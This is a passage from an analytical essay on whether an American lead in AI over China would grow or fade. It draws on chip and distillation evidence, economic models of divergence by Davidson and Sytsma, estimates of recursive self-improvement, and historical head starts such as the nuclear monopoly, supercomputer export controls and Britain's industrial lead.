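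Neither claim shows how many months distillation saves. It could save many, because the follower can start as soon as the leader's model goes on sale, without waiting for general improvements in efficiency. But the copy will tend to be weakest on tasks for which its developer collected few answers, and these may be the unusual tasks that benchmarks leave out. The follower also needs enough chips to train and run the copy, which is why Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls would make distillation harder.

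### What DeepSeek shows about chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that succeeded without many chips, because its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 about four months later. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once OpenAI had shown that this approach worked, other developers knew what to aim for, and Egan notes that following a known method takes far fewer resources than discovering one. DeepSeek may also have trained on o1's outputs. The short gap is good evidence that a new method can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a follower with DeepSeek's resources could have discovered it.

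DeepSeek is not a good test of what would happen if chip controls worked. Phillips-Robins and Tan think its 2025 models probably relied partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek's latest model used chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. DeepSeek says that access to compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. A company that wants more chips has a reason to say this, but it gains little by telling its customers that it is short of them.

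### Running many copies

If a Chinese company fully matched the best American model, the United States could still run about five times as many copies. Eight H100s are enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model, so the United States' 14.4 million H100-equivalents could run about 1.8 million copies and China's 2.8 million could run 350,000. Better algorithms don't close this gap, because a method that lets China run twice as many copies on the same chips does the same for the United States.

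A RAND commentary reproduced by Longterm Wiki predicted that Chinese models would match American ones on benchmarks. It warned policymakers not to overreact when that happened, because the United States would keep its real advantage, a far larger supply of chips. With more chips, a country can run more copies of a model to serve more customers, do more research experiments and search more software for flaws.

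The fivefold difference in copies is a rough estimate, because H100-equivalents leave out memory speed. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 million, though a full recount would have to adjust the American chips too. Huawei's best new chip likewise has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory speed. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 output, however, to be a version with much slower memory.

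Even American companies don't have enough chips for all their work. CNAS (2026) describes them limiting customers' usage, raising prices, cutting research or training smaller models, and says that demand has grown faster than every gain in efficiency. Chinese companies have to make the same choices with less computing power. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and free open-weight models must account for some of that difference, so it isn't a direct measure of how much AI each side can supply.

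### What would settle the question

The most useful missing fact is how much compute each leading Chinese model used, including for the experiments that preceded it. If these models used about a third as much as their American rivals, ordinary efficiency gains and the growth in Chinese compute can explain the lag. If they used a twentieth as much, Chinese developers must be copying a great deal or have much better methods than Egan's figure implies, unless the benchmarks are misleading.

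Government testing bodies could check the benchmarks by giving American and Chinese models the same unpublished tasks as soon as each model came out. They would need to include long, unfamiliar tasks as well as short questions, and allow each model the same computing per task. Repeating the tests for several years would keep the result from depending on which country had released a model most recently.

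Mythos is a partial test of how much distillation matters. Its public version, Fable 5, blocks most hacking requests, so Chinese companies can collect its answers on many other subjects much more easily than answers about hacking. If they match Mythos's general abilities within months but take much longer to match its hacking ability, distillation probably matters a lot. If they match both at about the same time, they probably didn't need distillation.

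The American rule on rented chips may be the best test for compute. Its deadline for existing data centres falls in February 2027, and new models take months to train, so any effect on the lag is unlikely to show before the second half of 2027. Researchers would also have to know whether Chinese companies had replaced the rented chips with smuggled, imported or Chinese ones. If total Chinese compute grew much less than expected and the lag on unpublished tests still stayed at four to seven months, it would be hard to argue that withholding chips prolongs a head start by much.

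## Whether a head start grows or fades

The best American models are only a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Followers may catch up by copying, or the lead may grow if the leader's AI speeds up its own development. Even if the lead stays at a few months, it will matter more if AI or the economy starts to improve much faster than today.

### How a fixed lag can produce a growing gap

If American output is eight times Britain's today and both economies grow at the same steady rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could end this pattern if it automated physical as well as mental work. A country can now use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could spend output on AI systems and robots, then spend what they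 produce on more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

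| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The follower stays exactly ten years behind, reaching the leader's starting output of 2 in year 10. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows because each decade brings more growth than the last. The leader's output would become infinite in year 10, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before some limit stops it. If growth levelled off at one doubling every two years, a ten-year lag would equal five doublings, or a 32-fold gap.

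### Trade and the size of the bloc

So far this example has no trade. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with each other and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

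He thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain's share started so small that it was still far below half afterwards, so it is a weak precedent for one country producing most of the total. The United States and its allies are a likelier candidate, since together they already produce more than half.

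No country or bloc makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60% of output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. A leader that needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories has to take this possibility seriously. Davidson thinks the leader would more plausibly reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that still let it pull ahead.

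A bloc also has to stay together. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold an alliance together. An alliance would have to rely mostly on ideology. That may not reassure countries whose citizens lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

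### Whether followers can copy fast enough

Technological diffusion is the objection that worries Davidson most. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart, steal it or learn from what the leader publishes. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology.

AI could make diffusion even harder to stop. American AI companies would have an enormous supply of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries, so the companies would compete to sell their services there. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in Germany to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban very profitable sales, and Chinese companies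 might take the customers.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a group of democracies that extended today's chip controls would be the most likely to make that effort, but he is unsure whether it would succeed. A country that sold its AI to the highest bidder would probably not outgrow the rest.

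Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasts, thinks Davidson expects too much from copying, because spies and engineers work at human speed. If the leader progressed at 100 times the normal pace, a copy that took rivals a year to make would be 100 years of normal progress behind. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work that thousands of employees do now.

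Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues. Much then depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepts that a six-month lag might be too large to overcome during an extremely fast acceleration. But he expects software improvements to slow eventually, which would let followers get AI about as good as the leader's while everyone was still building factories and robots. Kokotajlo expects the leader's factories to be multiplying so quickly by then that the leader would already have most of the world's useful industry.

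In 2025 Davidson estimated that machines and buildings would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, a six-month lead would let the leader expand its industry by about 40% before others caught up in AI, which is far from enough to dominate the world. If industry doubled every month, the same lead would allow a 64-fold expansion. Davidson now considers very fast doubling more plausible than he did then.

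A lead that would otherwise fade could become permanent if the leader used it to take something others couldn't get back. Davidson's example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep that advantage after everyone had the same technology. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the new energy.

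### RAND's model of three gaps

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, chip shortages and the time it takes to put AI to use. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), includes all three in a model of a leading bloc and a follower in a world with AGI. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z) and how much hardware they have (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader is at twice the follower's level, and 4.6 means a hundred times.

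Each gap changes every year as follows:

Change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

Change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

Change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The income gap, y, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If investment responds quickly, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce.

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
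|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary advantages that the leader has during its head start | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if the leader's better AI widens it faster than others can copy | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology encourages wider use | 0 to 1 |
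| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The sign of λx matters most. If it is +0.1 a year and nothing else affects the technology gap, the logarithm of the gap doubles in about seven years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold after another seven years. At −0.15 the logarithm halves in under five years, so a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold.

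### When the gaps widen

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Since λz is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, any positive λx violates the second condition, and the gaps widen. They can also widen when λx is negative. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, the product of λx and λz. Better technology then leads to wider use, the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology further, and the combined gap eventually grows by 10% a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

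A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can deploy AI, but it can protect the leader too. In this case a gap can widen without a positive λx if:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The leader spends its extra income on data centres, runs more AI in them, learns from that use and earns still more. With λx at −0.2, λh at −0.25, β at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.03, so the gap grows. But a μ of 0.1 is at the top of Sytsma's range and represents a mobilisation on the scale of a major war, with around 10% of national income going into AI infrastructure. He bases the lowest value, 0.003, on current spending. At that level, the leader would pull away only if the technology gap closed by about 3% a year or less, even with the strongest learning and the slowest closing of the hardware gap in his ranges.

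### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows the results after 20 years, first with investment that responds quickly and then with investment that responds slowly.

| Head start | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
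| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

For two equal economies to end up a hundredfold apart in 20 years, the leader's has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire output. In the middle group, the leaders are on average only about 30% richer than the followers after 20 years.

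A longer head start makes large gaps more common but hardly changes how often gaps close. This is because, in the model, whether a gap widens depends on the values of terms such as λx and β, while a head start mostly changes the initial gap. We therefore can't use the simulations to determine whether a long enough head start would change how the competition works, for example by letting the leader buy its rivals' best companies.

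Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove it in only two. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

### Acting after the leader has pulled ahead

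Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under denial, the follower slows the leader's technology and restricts its hardware. Under containment, the follower limits where the leader can deploy AI, for example by persuading other countries to adopt standards that shut out the leader's products. The table shows how many runs no longer reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, and the average delay in those that still did.

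| Follower's response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% avoided; 0.4 years' delay | 30% avoided; 2.6 years' delay |
| Strong denial | 12% avoided; 1.3 years' delay | 93% avoided; 6.9 years' delay |
| Weak containment | Under 1% avoided; no delay | 10% avoided; 0.4 years' delay |
| Strong containment | 1% avoided; 0.1 years' delay | 19% avoided; 1.3 years' delay |

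In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, a follower that starts strong denial while the income gap is still small avoids a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, twice as often as one that waits until the gap is fivefold.

These results depend on how strong Sytsma makes the responses. Strong denial subtracts only 0.06 from λx, while the positive values in his range average 0.25, so the technology usually stays self-reinforcing. A response that did far more damage, such as sabotage of the leader's data centres, might work much better. The results without self-reinforcing technology are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

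The follower also needs some way to carry out a denial strategy. China's critical minerals give it some leverage, but it can do less to restrict American hardware than the United States can do to restrict Chinese hardware.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The share of runs with a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he doesn't claim that it is a probability. He drew λx uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value makes the gaps widen. Over 60% of the runs were therefore bound to diverge, whatever else he chose.

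Readers who think self-reinforcing technology is less likely than Sytsma assumes can roughly adjust his results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, nearly four-fifths, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, about 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that λx is positive, and accepts the rest of the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, compared with 51% across all of Sytsma's runs.

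The upper limit of 0.5 is also poorly supported. Sytsma derives it from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, then assumes that half of the gain carries over to technology overall and that a quarter of that stays with the leader after others copy. On these assumptions, the leader pulls away at about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 matches that speed only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good, and beyond that point the leader pulls away faster and faster. With λx at 0.5, a 10% lead in technology becomes a hundredfold lead in under eight years, even if nothing else in the model widens the gap.

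In Sytsma's model, the gap can widen without limit, but he acknowledges that it might level off at a large size if followers caught up faster as it grew. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. If some tasks still needed people, extra AI would add less to output, which would probably delay a decisive advantage but not necessarily prevent one. The model leaves out alliances and third countries, as well as the accidents, misuse and loss of control that RAND's racing game includes. It describes income, not military power.

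The conditions under which the lead grows are more useful than the percentages because they show what researchers need to measure. The most important condition is whether the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development enough

AI already speeds up some AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this speeds up its work. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people and may never do so, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic can see how its researchers use AI, which outsiders can't, but it also benefits when customers and investors believe its models are improving quickly.

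Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the newest attempt to measure how strong this feedback is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, this happens only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the amount of further improvement made each year by more than 1%. If the increase is less than 1%, growth gradually slows.

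A better algorithm can affect later research directly, by giving researchers new ideas or using up the easy ones. For acceleration to sustain itself, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise research output by more than 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below that. AI adds an indirect effect, because better algorithms produce better AI, which then helps to find more improvements. Suppose algorithms that are 1% better directly raise research output by 0.4% and also make AI 0.5% more capable. Each 1% of extra capability would then have to raise research output by more than 1.2% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

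To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that, to sustain an acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, compared with a fourfold increase at 15%. On this estimate, the feedback exists but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they also see evidence that it has been getting stronger.

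The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, but faster coding may not speed up the discovery of better algorithms by the same amount. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, say the link between more capable AI and better algorithms is the most uncertain part of the calculation. They call their estimates a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. AI companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

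Sceptics expect the feedback to weaken as developers rely on it more. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, argues that adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more waste and repetition. It predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages that could weaken the feedback, including shortages of data, chips for experiments, and people with good judgement about what to try next.

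### What faster research would do to a lead between states

Fast progress doesn't show that AI research is self-reinforcing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the research gain from better AI by the added difficulty of making the next improvement. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, this ratio must be above 1 for the effect to grow from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a small improvement makes later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain gets through testing and training into the next model. The effective gain is then 6%. If the next improvement is also 8% harder to find, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect dies out.

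In Burtsev's basic model, more chips and researchers speed up progress without changing this ratio. A country with more compute could therefore stay ahead for years without its lead compounding. A ratio above 1 can also fall as research gets harder, so acceleration may end before the leader gains lasting dominance.

Burtsev then considers several developers who learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Their combined ratio is 1.1, so progress feeds on itself, which neither could manage alone. If one stops sharing, its improvements no longer come back to it through the other's work, and the ratio falls to 0.8. This result is purely theoretical, but it suggests a drawback of secrecy that the argument for blocking diffusion leaves out. The United States could probably tolerate that drawback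 more easily than most countries, because several leading developers work there and can learn from each other.

Self-reinforcing research could therefore speed up both sides without widening the gap between them. In Sytsma's terms, λx would still be negative if followers copied quickly enough and had the chips to use what they copied.

The speed-up that Eth and Davidson describe could make a short lag matter much more. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a six-month lag equals one doubling. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one or two months, the same lag equals three to six doublings, or an 8- to 64-fold difference in efficiency. But if the acceleration then ends and the follower is still only six months behind, it will reach the same level six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those six months to gain something the follower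 couldn't copy.

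## What earlier technological head starts gave the states that held them

A state can use a technological lead to gain territory, a treaty or a rival's obedience, and these gains can outlast the lead. Three leads that have ended show how much their holders gained in this way: the US monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, US control over supercomputer exports, and Britain's lead in industry.

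Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which means stopping another state from doing something, from compellence, which means making it do something it doesn't want to do. Control over other states requires compellence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could simply seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. The leading state's government must also be willing to carry out the threat, and have enough time to do so before other states copy the technology.

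### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No other state had one for the next four years, but the American arsenal was small.

| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The lower figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the higher ones from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. By the official count, the 1947 stockpile had a total explosive power of 0.26 megatons, about 13 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed more than 20 million of its people and still had a very large army in Europe.

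Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the atomic bomb to make the Soviet Union more cooperative when he met its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only increase Soviet distrust. At the conference, Molotov asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the talks made little progress. According to the Department of Energy, Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

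The monopoly also didn't keep communist governments from taking power in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and East Germany. Wu's study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), concludes that the bomb was too destructive to use in such disputes. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year, until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade, but Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. If so, the monopoly helped to deter a war.

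### How the Soviet Union caught up

In 1945, two leading US government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought 20 years more likely. According to the historian David Holloway, the Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, 20 months after its own target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

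Soviet nuclear research had been about as good as American research before the war, but the government set it aside to fight Germany. When the work resumed, spies helped, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. Wu quotes the American weapons scientist Herbert York, who came to doubt that espionage was the main reason the Soviets caught up so quickly. York pointed out that doing something is always easier once someone else has done it, even for those who know only that it can be done. OpenAI's rivals had the same advantage when they built their own reasoning models.

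The wide range of estimates mattered because a government that expects its monopoly to last 20 years has less reason to negotiate quickly than one that expects it to last four. Byrnes believed that the Soviet Union knew little about atomic energy.

### Why international control failed

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. In March 1946, advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material. They did not want to rely on inspection alone because the same plant could supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. A state that seized the authority's plants would need about a year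 to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other states time to respond.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a version of this plan with one large change. States that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

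The two sides disagreed most deeply about the order of steps. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and its negotiators never gave a date for destroying them. The Soviet Union wanted all states to ban and destroy their bombs first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to submit to control while the United States still had bombs and could halt the process at any stage. The Soviet plan would take away the main American counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check for a secret bomb project. President Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm.

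The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared sites, but its proposals did almost nothing about undeclared ones. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said international ownership would interfere in states' internal affairs. The Soviet government may also have wanted to hide how much the war had weakened the country.

The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because most UN members were closer to the United States. The United States had also insisted on a veto when states negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let others order its forces into action. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain in 1947, when the Soviet Union offered to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote.

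The commission adopted the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed within weeks.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb. But the American monopoly on the bomb was also an obstacle. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports the Soviet argument that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use the bomb to coerce other countries into accepting its plan.

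This history is awkward for Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that American leadership produced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that no other path has been shown to work. The United States got no agreement while it alone had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

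### Nuclear threats in general

One monopoly is a small sample, so researchers have also compared many threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann collected more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that states with nuclear weapons got their way without fighting 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none gave no statistical advantage. The 20% represents only ten successes in about 50 threats, so the gap could be due to chance. The data suggest that nuclear weapons don't help much with compellence, but not that they make it harder.

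Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear superiority. He studied 52 cases of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis and found that the state with the larger arsenal usually made the other back down. CNAS (2014) notes that the two findings may be compatible, since nuclear weapons could be poor tools of coercion in general and still affect crises between states that both have them.

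Both kinds of study have trouble accounting for cases in which a state got its way without making a threat. If a weak state gives way as soon as it sees that a rival has the bomb, no threat enters the data, and the recorded cases are mostly those in which the target was determined to resist. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions because they neglected this problem. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that their result holds after correcting for possible selection effects.

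### Supercomputers in the 1990s

American controls on supercomputers were closer to today's chip rules. They had country tiers and a performance limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the rules the Clinton administration introduced in January 1996, allies such as Japan and most of western Europe could buy freely. A second tier, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, needed a licence for machines above 10,000 MTOPS. A third tier, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers. A fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

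To set the limits, officials drew on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford. The three looked for the speed below which computers could not be controlled because companies sold too many, in too many places, to track. They then examined which military uses needed faster machines than that. They found that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and expected the same to be true of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. The government therefore had reason to think that the market would overtake the civilian limit it chose in about a year.

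The market repeatedly overtook the limit. Clinton raised the civilian limit for the third tier to 12,300 in 1999 and, after further increases, to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later, President George W. Bush announced a limit of 190,000. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was fast enough to come under the export rules, and Apple advertised this by surrounding it with tanks. Users could also link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work.

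In the late 1980s, before the tiers existed, the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. It refused to sell the more powerful model India wanted for scientific research, fearing it would help with nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1988 India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputers. The centre presented its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. It used many British-made processors in parallel and had a theoretical peak of about a billion operations a second. Programs ran well below that peak unless programmers could divide the work evenly among the processors.

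The refusal thus delayed India by about three years and led it to start a national supercomputer programme. It didn't stop India from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, but that is weak evidence about how well the controls worked, since India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without a supercomputer.

India could get around the refusal because the processors were sold openly. A country refused Nvidia's best chips today can't do this as easily, because the rules cover the chips themselves. The supercomputer case is therefore a better guide to how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date than to how quickly China will replace Nvidia.

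### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead lasted longest. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880, then fell to 14% by 1913. The United States had passed Britain by 1900, and Germany had by 1913.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson gives an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output, which is hard to match to the industrial revolution. Angus Maddison's estimates, the usual source for such long comparisons, put Britain's share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. The share rose eightfold only if counted from 1500, more than two centuries before the first cotton mills. From 1700 to 1870 it roughly tripled.

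This weakens Davidson's projection of a 70% share for the United States. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output, now 1 to 3, by eight gives roughly his result. The same calculation with Britain's rise after 1700 gives only about 52%, barely more than the 50% he thinks a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world.

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its industrial technology. It barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of many machines until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised how the machinery worked and left for the United States in 1789. Within a few years he was running a successful mill in Rhode Island. William Cockerill took British textile machinery designs to what is now Belgium. These leaks started industries abroad, but the countries that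 received them still needed decades to train workers, build railways and find capital. Britain then lost its lead mainly because larger countries industrialised, and the United States and Germany moved ahead in newer industries such as steel, chemicals and electrical goods.

Britain used its technological lead to gain power over others while the lead lasted. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, its steamships could travel up Chinese rivers against the wind and current, and Britain forced China to open five ports to trade and give up Hong Kong. In the same years, Britain invaded Afghanistan to install a friendly ruler, and lost nearly the whole Kabul garrison when it retreated in 1842. Better technology was decisive where a fleet could reach what Britain wanted and then leave, but not where an army had to govern a hostile population.

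### What the cases have in common

| | Nuclear monopoly | Supercomputer controls | Britain's industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of lead | Four years | Often only a few years for a given level of speed | About a century |
| Ease of copying | Hard, but possible for a large state with spies and a crash programme | Fairly easy once fast processors were on general sale | Easy to copy a machine, slow to build an economy around it |
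| Use without major war | Deterred attack; poor at extracting concessions | Could refuse sales or attach conditions to them | Trade, loans and small wars against weaker states |
| Willingness to use it | High against Japan, low afterwards | High for refusing sales | High |

Britain got more control from its monopoly than the United States got from its own, partly because Britain's lead lasted longer and partly because it could use its ships in a limited way against opponents who couldn't strike back at London. Its lead gave it no comparable power over France, Germany or the United States.

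Japan comes closest to being an exception. It surrendered days after the atomic bombings, and the United States then occupied it and rewrote its constitution. But Japan had already lost its navy and most of its conquests, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, so historians still disagree about how much the bomb contributed to the surrender.

### Whether AI would be different

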